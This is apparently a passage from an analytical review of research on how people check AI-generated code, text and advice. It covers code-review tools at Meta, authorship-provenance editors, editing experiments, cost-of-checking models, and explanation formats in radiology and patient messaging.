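Reviewers told Meta that they felt compelled to read and vet any AI patch before approving the code. Reviews also took longer when more patches were displayed, even if the reviewer neither approved nor rejected them. The students in the TreeWriter study, by contrast, skimmed the changes, but they were working on practice essays, whereas the Meta reviewers were professionals whose approval would let the code into the company's products. Visible edits seem to prompt checking when the person feels responsible for the result.

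Meta treated the extra time as a fault and collapsed the patches to fix it. That makes sense if the author is the right person to check them, and Maddila and colleagues argue that fixing the code is the author's job. But the trials measured time and not errors, so they can't show whether reviewers were catching bad patches, in which case collapsing them removed a useful second check, or whether it only saved thousands of people from rereading what the author would read anyway. Authors accepted patches at about the same rate in both trials, which hints that the reviewers' attention had little effect, but they could still have accepted worse patches at the same rate.

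### Ranking the parts of a large diff

AI coding agents can change dozens of files in one session. A diff that large has the same problem as the rewritten paragraph, and reading both versions side by side is no longer practical. Software can help by flagging the parts most likely to need attention.

*From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) describes Spotlight, a feature at Meta. A language model first flags regions of the diff that deserve scrutiny, then discards weak candidates in a second pass. The reviewer sees a short list ordered by severity, with a reason for each entry. Spotlight prioritises logic, security and speed problems over style. In an earlier sample of Meta's AI reviews, 2% of comments concerned security, compared with 19% of human reviewers' comments.

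The researchers tested Spotlight on 298 AI-assisted changes. In 208 of them, human reviewers had found at least one real problem, and in the other 90 the problems had already been fixed. For the 208 problematic changes, at least one of Spotlight's top five findings hit the location of a real defect 9.8% of the time. Meta's existing AI reviewer managed 3.0%. That is a threefold improvement, but a reviewer who read only the top five regions would still have missed every known defect in about nine problematic changes out of ten. (Some of the misses may be real defects that the human reviewers overlooked, since their comments served as the answer key.)

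Spotlight also had to judge whether a change needed any comment at all. It was right about 58.2% of the problematic changes, compared with 23.9% for the older reviewer, and the paper attributes this to sharper discrimination. Its figures for all 298 changes suggest otherwise. Spotlight's overall score was 59.4% and the older reviewer's was 45.4%. If these are simple shares of correct calls, as the paper's description implies, Spotlight raised a false alarm on about 38% of the 90 clean changes and the older reviewer on about 5%. The sensitivity of each is then

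$$d'_{\text{Spotlight}} = z(0.582) - z(0.378) \approx 0.52$$

$$d'_{\text{older}} = z(0.239) - z(0.049) \approx 0.95$$

On this task, Spotlight flagged changes more readily but was worse at distinguishing problematic changes from clean ones. It may still be the better tool, since checking clean code unnecessarily takes a few minutes, while a missed security hole can do much more harm. It also gave its first comments in 55 seconds instead of nearly six minutes. But a reviewer shouldn't assume that the regions it leaves unmarked are safe.

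Spotlight is part of a larger system that is also meant to show whether the whole change does what the programmer asked for. One model infers the programmer's purpose from the conversation with the coding agent, another describes in plain words what the diff does, and a third scores the gap between the two from 0 to 100. The gap tended to shrink over successive versions of a change even when programmers couldn't see the score. When they could, it shrank by a further 5.76 points (p = 0.026, one-sided). However, these programmers had chosen to use the new interface and may have been more careful to begin with, and a second statistical test fell just short of significance.

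Meta now lets some authors approve their own AI-assisted changes, without a colleague reviewing them first, if these signals look good. By late spring 2026, the company had traced no defects to such changes, but it had undone 0.33% of them after they went in, compared with 0.17% of ordinary changes. With rates this low and about 78 authors a week completing the process, the difference may reflect only a handful of cases. It is still a reason to keep tracking the results before more teams stop requiring a colleague's review.

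Reviewers ask for more than a list of risky regions. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 programmers in 31 countries about code written by AI agents. Most did not object to it on principle, but their willingness to review it depended on whether the change had a limited scope and a stated reason, whether someone had tested it beyond the automatic checks, and whether a person would answer for it afterwards. A diff provides none of this, but whoever proposes deleting "may" from the drug sentence could attach the trial result that justifies the stronger claim. A reviewer who finds no such result has a good reason to keep the word.

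## Records of who wrote what

Most editors remove the coloured mark from a suggestion once the writer accepts it, so she has to remember which words were hers. *Who Asked for This?* (2026) reports that people later misremember whether ideas and wording came from them or from the AI, especially when they mixed the two. Several writing tools keep a record of which parts of a text came from the person and which from the AI, known as *provenance*. InkSync kept one for its audit view.

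### Following text from keystroke to final draft

Software can record who wrote what only if it logs the writing as it happens. *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* (2026) describes how this was done for 1,447 sessions in which people wrote stories and essays with suggestions from GPT-3, an early language model. The log tags every insertion as the user's or the model's. A program then replays each session, keeps each character's tag, and counts how many characters from each source remain in the final text.

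Suppose a writer accepts a 120-character sentence from the model, deletes 40 characters and types 30 of her own. Of the 110 characters now in the sentence, 80 (73%) came from the model. If she had read the model's sentence in another window and typed it out herself, all of it would count as hers. A story would also count entirely as a journalist's if she took the angle from a chatbot but wrote every word herself. Like InkSync's audit view, this count leaves out whatever the model deleted.

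A tool also needs a rule for text that nobody typed into it. *DraftMarks* (Siddiqui, Nasseri and colleagues, 2025) attributes to AI any text that its software can't match to keystrokes, including text pasted from other programs, so a paragraph pasted from the writer's own notes would count as the AI's. *Who Asked for This?* argues against labeling text as either "human" or "AI", because those labels can't explain how proofreading, revising and rewriting each shaped the same passage. It proposes linking each request to the passage it concerned and the changes that followed.

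### Records for writers, readers and examiners

*The HaLLMark Effect* (Hoque, Mashiat and colleagues, 2024) describes HaLLMark, an editor with GPT-4 built in that shows the writer a record of who wrote what. It colours any text she pastes from the model, puts her prompts on a timeline and displays the AI's share in a pie chart. Any coloured text she rewrites loses its colour, but she can label it "AI-influenced" by hand. The researchers chose manual labelling because the automatic methods they tried for detecting influence were unreliable.

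Thirteen published creative writers each spent 20 minutes on a story with HaLLMark and 20 minutes on another in a plain editor with a chat panel. Text copied word for word from the AI made up 13.66% of the stories from the plain editor and 3.48% of those from HaLLMark, though the writers sent about as many prompts with each tool. They felt more comfortable about publishing the HaLLMark story under their own name (4.92 out of 7, against 3.39), but with so few people the uncertainty ranges overlap.

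Part of the fall in AI text may come from how HaLLMark measures it. One writer said that watching the highlighted text "encouraged me to modify text generated by the machine", and a quick paraphrase lowers the percentage as much as a thorough rethink. The writers labelled another 2.99% of their text as AI-influenced. Even with this included, the total is less than half the plain editor's figure, so they probably did use less of the AI's wording, but they may have used just as many of its ideas. The difference between wording and ideas matters if a publisher sets a limit. Hoque and colleagues found that the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, recommended capping AI-generated text at 5% without explaining how to measure it.

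DraftMarks shows readers the writing history within the finished text. Masking tape covers passages that the AI generated, smudges show where it changed the tone, and eraser crumbs open the writer's prompts. Some readers also see traces of glue where the writer discarded a suggestion. Siddiqui and colleagues interviewed 21 people about these marks. Teachers liked seeing where a student had struggled, but academic reviewers had little use for the marks, and one called them "extra work".

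In the main study, 70 people read a 600-word essay on children and social media. Half saw DraftMarks, and the others saw the AI's sentences highlighted beside the chat log. On questions about the essay and how its author had worked with the AI, the DraftMarks group averaged 4.29 out of 7 and the other group 2.86. Yet the groups gave similar ratings, 5.74 and 5.24 out of 7, when asked whether they had enough information to assess the writing process. Highlights and a chat log seem to make readers feel better informed than they are. The study didn't test whether either display helped anyone find a mistake in the essay.

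In *HUMANLY*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe an online editor that records the writing process for someone who wants evidence of it, such as a teacher or a conference organiser. That person sets the rules for AI use. The editor logs typing, pasting, requests to the built-in AI and each time the writer leaves the page. It then issues a certificate with statistics, a replay of the session and a digital signature. The signature lets a reader check that nobody has altered the signed parts since.

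Zhu and colleagues surveyed 30 people in each of three roles. Those who inspected certificates averaged 4.36 out of 5 on questions about fairness and trust. Writers averaged 3.73 on a different set of questions, and some were uneasy about the detailed recording. The inspectors saw prepared screenshots, so their ratings suggest that a certificate is convincing, but not that it leads people to the right verdict.

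Humanly can also check for software that types for the writer. In a test, it flagged 17 of 20 sessions run by an AI agent and none of 17 by people, though 17 sessions are too few to rule out a false-positive rate of 16%. It can't detect a writer copying from a chatbot on her phone. Zhu and colleagues state that a certificate covers only what happened inside the editor and is not a verdict on authorship.

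### Marking AI text as the writer adopts it

Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026), in *Who Owns the Text?*, recommend that writing tools offer suggestions only on request, keep them short, match them to the writer's style, and present the assistant as a coach rather than a co-author. They also recommend making AI text look different while the writer decides whether to adopt it. In their editor, a suggestion of at most one sentence appears in grey and turns black when the writer presses Tab. Requiring the keypress is meant to make adopting the words a deliberate choice.

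Writers using the editor still felt that text written with AI help was less their own. In the experiment, 176 people wrote an email without AI, a proposal with AI suggestions and a cover letter with an AI coach called Emma. On a seven-point scale, their sense of ownership was 1.03 points lower for the proposal and 0.85 points lower for the letter than for the email. Each task involved a different kind of document, so the AI may not explain the whole difference.

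Both AI tasks used the grey text, so the experiment can't show what the marking contributed, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. They also acknowledge that their marks don't last, because accepted AI text is "visually indistinguishable" from the writer's own. For future tools, they suggest faint permanent marks and a running percentage.

One of their results is a good argument for keeping such a record, because it suggests that writers can feel more ownership of a text even when they wrote less of it. Half the participants received suggestions matched to a sample of their own writing. Their sense of ownership was 0.43 points higher than that of the other participants, but they took about five percentage points more of their wording from the AI.

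### Editing with and without a source label

A provenance record may also change how people edit if they see it before they start. Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Accepted with Minor Revisions* with 297 people who had a background in computer science. The researchers had GPT-4o write new abstracts for 45 computer science papers from 2024, using an excerpt from each paper. Each participant edited three abstracts, with the excerpts alongside. The researchers randomly assigned participants to edit either the published human abstracts or the AI versions, and randomly decided whether to tell them the source.

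Without knowing the source, 159 reviewers compared the edited abstracts with the published ones. Three reviewers judged each abstract. One of each participant's three abstracts was chosen at random, and the participant earned a $15 bonus if at least two reviewers accepted it. The table shows the amount of editing as the smallest number of single-character changes needed to turn the first version into the last.

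| Abstract | Source | Number edited | Average characters changed | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | Hidden | 225 | 310 | 73.0% |
| Human-written | Disclosed | 219 | 248 | 73.6% |
| AI-written | Hidden | 225 | 245 | 70.6% |
| AI-written | Disclosed | 222 | 211 | 77.3% |

Participants who didn't know the source changed about 63 fewer characters, or roughly ten words, in the AI-written abstracts (p = 0.029). This estimate comes from a regression, so it differs slightly from the gap in the table. Those with doctorates instead edited the AI-written abstracts more heavily.

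Disclosing the source reduced editing of the human-written abstracts by 62 characters (p = 0.045) and of the AI-written abstracts by 35 (p = 0.18). Hazra and colleagues infer that the label matters mainly for human text, perhaps because people defer to a named expert or worry about overstepping. The data are too noisy to support this inference. The two reductions differ by only 27 characters, and the published averages and spreads imply that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. The test that gave p = 0.045 also treats three abstracts edited by the same person as if three different people had edited them, which probably overstates the strength of the evidence.

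Nothing in the paper's results suggests that an AI label makes people edit AI text more. The conclusion states that it did, but the average amount of editing went down. Among participants who knew they were editing AI text, those willing to use AI themselves edited less than those who weren't. A label meant as a warning could reassure people who already like the technology.

### Less scrutiny or better drafts

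Participants may have edited the AI abstracts lightly because they checked them less or because the drafts needed less work. The second explanation has some support. Participants who didn't know the source rated the AI abstracts as more readable (73 out of 100, against 68), and reviewers accepted the edited versions of both kinds at about the same rate. But no reviewer judged an unedited abstract, so the trial can't show whether editing improved the abstracts. The human abstracts received the most changes, even though they had already been good enough for leading conferences.

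The number of changed characters is a doubtful measure of scrutiny, just as the amount of colour in a diff is a poor guide to how much the meaning changed. If an AI abstract overstates a result as "The drug reduces pain in patients", correcting it to "may reduce" and "some patients" takes ten characters. Rewriting it as "Patients feel less pain with this drug" takes more than twice as many and keeps the overstatement. An unchanged abstract, like an unedited reply to a patient, may have been checked carefully or not at all. People with doctorates edited more heavily, perhaps because they checked more closely, or perhaps just because they disliked the AI's style more.

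Hazra and colleagues didn't plant any errors, so they couldn't count how many the participants caught. Planting errors in both kinds of abstract would have let them distinguish between the two explanations, at least for factual mistakes. If participants caught fewer errors in the AI's text, that would suggest they edited it more lightly because they scrutinized it less.

The editing logs had gaps as well. The researchers had disabled copying from the editor to keep participants from using AI, but *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), which reanalysed the logs, dropped 22 of the 891 sessions because they appeared to be AI-assisted.

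### Surveillance of writers

A log detailed enough to establish who wrote a sentence also records the writer's hesitations and abandoned ideas. Hoque and colleagues designed HaLLMark for writers who want to monitor their own use of AI, and it lets them correct its labels. But they warn that publishers could use it to police writers. Zhu and colleagues have the same worry about Humanly, whose certificates could be used to punish writers without further inquiry. Writers can keep their records private, but they are less free to do so once a teacher or editor asks to see them and refusing looks suspicious.

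*I never knew what Provena did* (2026), a study of authorship tracking in a programming course, describes an earlier tool that let students check their own files for signs of plagiarism. It flagged nearly every file because students had pasted in the starter code they were told to use.

Typing records can also reveal medical information about the writer. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026) notes that variation in the time between keystrokes correlates with the progression of early Parkinson's disease. It proposes a cryptographic proof that shows a writing session fits human patterns without disclosing the timings. The proof would protect the writer's medical privacy, but it certifies only that some human composed the text, not which one.

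*Human-AI Interaction Traces as Blackout Poetry* (2026) suggests using the record for a different purpose, to help readers see the writer's choices as creative work. In blackout poetry, a poet makes a new work by striking out most of the words on an existing page. A display in that style would show what the writer kept and cut from the AI's text. It would be less useful to an examiner, partly by design.

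### Putting a number on human contribution

Some researchers have tried to calculate a person's contribution without recording the process. One recent score compares how surprising a language model finds the final text with and without the person's prompt:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{\text{surprise given the prompt}}{\text{surprise without the prompt}}$$

If the prompt reduces the surprise from 100 units to 40, the score is 0.6, which supposedly means the person contributed 60%. Amin, Lu and Yin (2026), in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, show how easily this score can mislead. They told models to include eight meaningless items, such as the code "PX-7A9-A11", in news articles. Such a code is almost impossible to predict without the prompt and almost certain with it, so it is counted as nearly all human work. The same articles from one model averaged 85% human when scored with the whole prompt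 and 15% when scored with the codes removed from the prompt.

HaLLMark and Humanly count what people typed and pasted, so this trick doesn't work on them. Amin and colleagues recommend process records over scores of this kind. But a process record misses anything that happened before it started. If a writer types in a prompt that another chatbot composed, the log counts the prompt as hers. Amin and colleagues prove that better modelling can't recover this missing history. If the same prompt and text could have come from a person who contributed 80% or from one who contributed nothing, any single estimate must be wrong by at least 40 points in one of the two cases.

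Even a complete log wouldn't show how important each contribution was. An editor who adds the word "not" to a page of AI text may have made the only change that matters while writing well under 1% of the page.

### Origin is not evidence of checking

A provenance record, which shows who wrote each passage, can mislead a reviewer about what needs checking. Suppose one doctor sends a reply written entirely by AI after comparing each sentence with the patient's surgical record, while another types a wrong answer from memory. The provenance record would mark the first reply as the AI's and the second as the doctor's own, so a colleague who trusted human text more would check the first instead of the second. The record is more useful for directing a reviewer to passages written by a model known to invent things.

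A log can even make fact-checking look suspicious. Humanly records when a writer leaves the page but not where she goes, and it lists frequent exits as a suspicious pattern. A writer who keeps leaving to look up facts would produce the same entries as one who keeps leaving to consult a chatbot. Teachers can reduce this problem by putting the sources inside the editor, which Humanly allows. To record the checking itself, the software would have to log which source the writer opened and which claim she compared with it, which would mean monitoring her even more closely.

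## Why people leave visible errors uncorrected

The ophthalmologist who left "one week" in the draft about hair-washing had already noticed the problem, so a diff or a record of authorship would have made no difference.

To correct a visible error, a reviewer normally has to see the passage, suspect that it is wrong, check it against another source, and make the correction. In the drug sentence, she sees that "may" is gone, suspects that the claim is now too strong, looks up the trial, and puts the word back.

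Suppose reviewers see 90% of the errors in a text, suspect half of those they see, confirm 70% of those they suspect, and fix 90% of those they confirm. They will correct about 28% of the errors (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9). Highlighting that let them see every error would raise this only to about 32%, but raising the share they suspect from 50% to 80% would raise it to about 45%. These numbers are invented, but they fit the InkSync results, in which people accepted 77% of the false statements even though the editor had marked each one.

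### When a check is worth the time

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argued that people who accept wrong output are often making a strategic choice. They weigh the effort of checking against what a right answer is worth to them. The paper makes this argument in words, but a simple inequality expresses much of it. Let *p* be the chance that the output is wrong, *q* the chance that a check finds the error, *L* the loss if the error gets through, and *c* the cost of the check. Without a check, the expected loss is *pL*. With one, it is *p*(1 − *q*)*L*, plus the cost *c*. The check therefore pays when

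$$p \times q \times L > c$$

Suppose 2% of drafts contain an error, a check finds 70% of the errors, and each one that gets through takes an hour to sort out. A check then saves an average of 0.02 × 0.7 × 60 = 0.84 minutes, or about 50 seconds. If the vendor halves the error rate, the saving drops to about 25 seconds. InkSync's users took 44 seconds on average to verify an edit. Under these assumptions, a check of that length would save slightly more time than it took at the original error rate, but would waste time at the lower one.

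Fixing an error also takes time. If each repair takes ten minutes, catching an error saves 50 minutes instead of 60, and the 50-second limit falls to 42 seconds. A reviewer who thinks the error hardly matters may skip even a repair that takes a few seconds, which is roughly what the ophthalmologist did.

Few people calculate whether checking an AI's answer is worth the effort, but their behaviour can still change as if they had. Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five online experiments in which 731 people had to pick a maze's true exit from four options. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was usually set to be right 80% of the time. When it gave no explanation, people accepted more of its wrong suggestions in 25-by-25 mazes than in 10-by-10 mazes, where tracing the route is easy. They accepted fewer when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. The puzzles were low-stakes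 and the researchers tried to minimise the influence of trust, so the results don't show that effort explains every case of automation bias.

### Better systems and shorter checks

Skipping a check can be sensible when the system is good. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how long a reviewer should keep looking. In this model, an error that is present takes a certain time to find on average, and each further minute of searching is less likely to turn one up, because the remaining risk keeps shrinking. The reviewer should stop when another minute of searching would save less than a minute of later trouble. That happens when the chance of a remaining error falls to

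$$\frac{\text{average time to find an error}}{L - \text{repair time}}$$

In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find, 10 minutes to repair and 600 minutes to deal with if it gets through. The reviewer should stop when the remaining risk is 5/590, or about 0.85%. Lijo's formula for the checking time then gives these results:

| Drafts that contain an error | Best checking time | Drafts sent with an error |
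|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0.5% |

A twentyfold improvement in the AI saves the reviewer a lot of time but removes less than half of the errors that reach the reader. In Lijo's words, a better model makes the work "faster, not cleaner" until it is good enough that nobody should check it. The 0.85% figure is constant under the assumed search pattern but varies under other assumptions.

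People may be less likely to find an error when errors are rarer. In Wolfe's search experiment, people missed far more objects when the objects were rare, and *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that verifying highly accurate output can take more effort for this reason. If *p* halves in the first example and *q* falls from 0.7 to 0.6, the limit drops to 22 seconds, compared with 25 if *q* stays at 0.7.

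All of this assumes that reviewers know the error rate, and people seem to adjust only weakly to it. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool drawing ten diagrams, with one, three or five failures. Participants then bid to use the tool on new tasks, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. At the same failure rates, that chance would have been worth 45, 35 or 25 cents, but the average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. Participants' doubts about writing their own prompts, which the new tasks required, could explain the low bids, but the bids should still have fallen more steeply as failures increased. The experiment measured whether people would use the tool, not how carefully they would check its work.

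In Lijo's model, overestimating the system wastes more time than underestimating it. If more than about 8.5% of drafts contain an error and the reviewer thinks the rate is a tenth of what it is, she spends about 12 minutes less on each draft, but dealing with the extra errors brings the total to 33.5 minutes more than if she had known the true rate. Thinking the rate is ten times too high adds only 7 minutes. Lijo also tested this on AI reviewers checking company figures. When told the error rate was a tenth of its true value, they checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when told the true rate. This is weak evidence about people, though they would have the same reason to skip checks.

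A reviewer has to check drafts to find out whether checking is unnecessary. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below the 0.85% threshold, she would need to check 352 drafts in a row and find no errors.

### When someone else bears the loss

So far *L* has been a single number, but the reviewer may bear only a small part of the loss. If an error costs an hour and she bears only six minutes of it, the 50-second check is worth five seconds of her time. The patient or the colleague who finds the mistake bears the rest. Skipping the check may then be rational for the reviewer but bad for the hospital. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) formally models this conflict, with a worker who chooses how much to check and an institution that has its own loss from failure.

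Conscience, fear of a lawsuit, and a sense of responsibility, which Meta's code reviewers seemed to feel, give reviewers a greater stake in correcting errors.

An employer could try to raise the reviewer's stake by paying for accurate work, but this becomes very expensive as the AI improves. Suppose a check costs the reviewer 50 cents' worth of effort and she earns a bonus for every correct reply. With *p* at 2% and *q* at 70%, checking raises her chance of the bonus by only 1.4 percentage points, so the bonus must be about $36 per reply to make checking worthwhile. If the error rate falls to 0.2%, it must be about $357. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that under any bonus scheme based only on whether the finished work is accurate, the pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows without limit as the AI's errors disappear.

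They propose planting errors in some tasks and paying reviewers a bonus for each one they correct. With errors planted in 5% of replies, a bonus of about $14 would be enough, however accurate the AI is, and the hospital would pay it on only 3.5% of replies. The scheme assumes that reviewers respond to money in a calculating way and can't tell planted errors from real ones. Someone also has to make sure no planted error reaches a patient.

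Reviewers who are willing to correct errors may still run out of time. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of an agency whose applicants use AI to write three times as many applications. Even if better screening halves its error rate, the agency will approve 50% more harmful applications than before.

### When rejecting an answer means supplying a better one

Software often makes approval the easiest choice, because accepting takes one click while rejecting opens a form. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of that extra work on 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI had supposedly read from it, and judged whether the figure was correct.

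The researchers varied three things independently in a 2 × 2 × 2 design, which gave eight groups. Half of the workers had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's, while the rest only had to reject it. The first three AI figures were all correct for half of the workers and all wrong for the other half. Half could also earn a £0.75 bonus by finishing in the most accurate tenth. The researchers scored only the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

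Workers who had to supply the right figure made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. They also rejected fewer correct ones, and their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the other workers, though accuracy was unchanged in a regression that allowed for differences between workers. Beck and colleagues emphasise the missed errors, but the extra work seems mainly to have made workers more reluctant to reject any figure, shifting them from Reviewer B's behaviour back towards Reviewer A's. Looking for the right figure may also have shown some workers that the AI's was correct. The requirement would still do harm in a job where missing an error is much worse than making a needless correction.

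Beck and colleagues suggest having one group flag errors and another correct them, so that flagging an error never creates work for the person who flags it. That would probably suit large labelling projects better than a doctor's inbox.

Workers who were sceptical of AI in a survey a week earlier caught more errors and were more accurate than enthusiasts, but they also rejected more correct figures. The test favoured suspicion because four of the seven scored figures were wrong. Rejecting every figure would have scored 57%, and accepting every figure 43%. In an office where 2% of drafts are wrong, the same scepticism could easily lower accuracy, so it isn't clear that hiring sceptics as reviewers would help.

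The bonus had no consistent effect, although money had reduced overreliance in the mazes. One likely reason is that the bonus was small. Only a tenth of the workers could win it, so it was worth 7.5 pence on average for ten tables, compared with 50 cents for each maze. Another is that paying workers more doesn't raise *q* for errors they lack the knowledge to recognise. Workers caught 82% of misspelt or invented figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or emissions category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules.

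### Misread questions about soccer

Researchers can use spoken requests to study cases where people see a misunderstanding but don't correct it. In *Who's That Player?* (Lee, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 16 people wearing headsets watched reconstructed soccer clips and asked questions such as "Who passed it?" In one condition, the system only spoke its answer. In the other, it also showed how it had interpreted the question, for example by putting name badges on possible players or marking a moment on a timeline. In some trials, the researchers made the system choose a plausible but less likely interpretation.

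The display helped people see what the system had assumed. They rated the ease of telling which player the system meant at 5.9 out of 7, compared with 4.7 for voice alone. Phrases that corrected the system, such as "not that", appeared in 5.6% of all queries with the display and 3.3% without it (p = 0.039), counting follow-ups to answers that were right. With the display, people corrected 38% of the system's misreadings and left 62% uncorrected, which Lee and colleagues call a gap between visibility and action.

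Lee and colleagues blame the effort of making corrections. Participants could correct the system only by speaking, so they had to describe the right player or moment precisely while the clip kept playing. They recommend letting people tap a badge or drag the timeline instead. This is sensible, but the study never varied how much effort a correction took, and participants may have had other reasons for leaving errors alone. The display made it only slightly easier to tell what had gone wrong (5.1 against 4.3, a difference that could be due to chance), so some people probably saw the system's interpretation without suspecting it was wrong. Others may have found the answer close enough.

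The software counted corrections by looking for set phrases, so it missed people who asked again in different words, and the true gap may be smaller. The display also did not significantly increase corrections of any one type of misreading. The share of queries with correcting phrases rose most clearly, from zero to 14.1%, for questions about players that the system had supposedly understood. Lee and colleagues see this as active checking, but it could also mean that participants sometimes had in mind something other than the reading the researchers considered correct.

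### Explanations that make checking cheaper

An explanation can reduce the effort needed to check an AI's answer. In the maze experiments, some people saw the AI's route drawn as a line to the exit. When the exit was wrong, the line went through a wall. In the largest mazes, 50 by 50 squares, people with the line accepted fewer wrong exits than people without it. In the smaller mazes, the line made no clear difference.

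The same route written out as "left, left, up, right" was no better than no explanation, because people had to trace it through the maze themselves. The most effective version turned the line blue where it crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw that version accepted no wrong exits.

Vasconcelos and colleagues made sure that every wrong answer came with a visible fault. Language models don't guarantee this, because they can justify a wrong answer fluently. A convincing justification lowers the reviewer's estimate of *p*, but it doesn't change *c* if she would still have to open the patient's record to test it. She then has less reason to check than if she had seen only the answer.

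*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared kinds of explanation in an experiment with 101 American radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and a scan. One group worked without AI. Each of the other three received GPT-4's advice as either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The ranges in the table depend on whether the explanation was correct.

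| Format of the advice | AI's own accuracy | Right diagnoses followed | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no explanation | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the AI's errors. The last column doesn't support that, since radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as the group with hardly any explanation. The AI was also right more often when it reasoned step by step. The reasoning group was still ahead after one statistical adjustment for this, but its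 advantage was no longer significant when the researchers kept only the cases in which the AI was equally right or wrong in every format.

The radiologists don't seem to have used the reasoning to check the diagnosis. They followed correct diagnoses 91% of the time when the reasoning was sound and 94% of the time when it was flawed. If they had checked the steps, flawed reasoning should have made them more doubtful.

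The list of five diagnoses did the most harm when the AI was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a long list looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of diagnoses that aren't on it. That may be right, but the AI made different mistakes in each format, and the mistakes on the lists may have been more convincing. Some radiologists would have reached the same wrong diagnosis without the AI.

A tool that drafts replies to patients could link each claim to the sentence in the record that supports it, so that the doctor could see a mismatch in a few seconds. A paragraph explaining why the advice is sound would give her more to read without giving her anything to check it against.

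### Editing a draft or starting again

A doctor can also discard an unsatisfactory draft. In July 2026, Dartmouth's article *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* reported that physicians may spend longer editing AI drafts than they would spend writing the replies themselves. The article describes the research behind *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, which used about 144,000 of its 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians to train models. Each test set contained 100 to 300 messages.

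The editing figures are software estimates, not timings of doctors at work. The software compared each draft with a reply that a clinician had written and estimated how much she would have to add and delete to turn the draft into her reply. By this measure, the best drafts would reduce editing by 25–26%, while a reply written by another clinician would reduce it by only 24%. The colleague's replies were presumably acceptable, so much of this "editing" must consist of preferences that a busy doctor would let go. The measure is therefore a poor guide to how long she would spend on a draft.

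The claim about time appears to rest on the judgment of Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author. He said that a doctor who has to change 75% of a draft may spend more time and energy than if she had started from a blank page, and guessed that drafts help substantially only when she changes less than 30%. His colleagues report saving about a quarter of their time on shorter messages. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* also found signs of a modest gain in New York audit logs, where drafts shortened the turnaround of messages by 6.76%, although clinicians took slightly more steps to handle them. But turnaround isn't the same as working time, and the study was observational.

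Some drafts need to be replaced entirely. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while the three small models in the Dartmouth study did so in 2% without special instructions. In one case, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The AI draft suggested that the medication might require some changes to her diet. The physician deleted this and asked whether she might be pregnant. A doctor who sent the draft unchanged would have risked an omission error by not asking about pregnancy.

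## Prompts, warnings and delays that make people check

A *cognitive forcing function* is an interface step that makes a person think before they can proceed, for example by requiring them to decide first or name an assumption. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt doctors who are about to settle on the first diagnosis that fits. If the doctor had read the nauseous patient's message and written down her own first question before the software showed her a draft, she might well have written "Could you be pregnant?" A draft about diet would then have looked incomplete.

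### How each kind should work

Deciding first protects the reviewer's judgment from anchoring, because she forms it before she sees the AI's draft. Checking then takes a few seconds, because she can compare the draft with an answer she has already written, and a disagreement gives her a reason to look further. But she does much of the work the draft was meant to save her.

Some tools delay the answer, perhaps by half a minute, in the hope that the user will think about the case, but she can wait without doing so. Others hide the answer until she clicks to see it, which at least gives her the chance to think first.

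Other prompts appear after the draft. The software could prompt the doctor to identify assumptions in the reply about swimming, and the doctor might notice that it assumes a pool. The software could also prompt the doctor to give a counterargument, or to consider what would happen if part of the advice were wrong. These prompts should help most when the reviewer knows enough to spot an error but has no reason to suspect one.

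A reliability cue gives the reviewer an estimate of how likely the output is to be wrong, in general or in this case, so that she can focus on the doubtful drafts. It doesn't force her to check them. The estimate is *p* in the inequality *p* × *q* × *L* > *c*. Vasconcelos and colleagues see forcing functions as changing *c*, the effort of checking, rather than *p*. On that view, someone who has had to think about the case anyway has already done much of the checking.

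Finally, a tool can require the writer to keep making choices while the model generates the text, so that she has helped shape the draft by the time it is finished.

### Holding back the answer

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment on AI advice, and later studies of forcing functions build on it. The 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had less. A simulated AI named an ingredient to replace and explained its suggested substitutes, but it named the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time.

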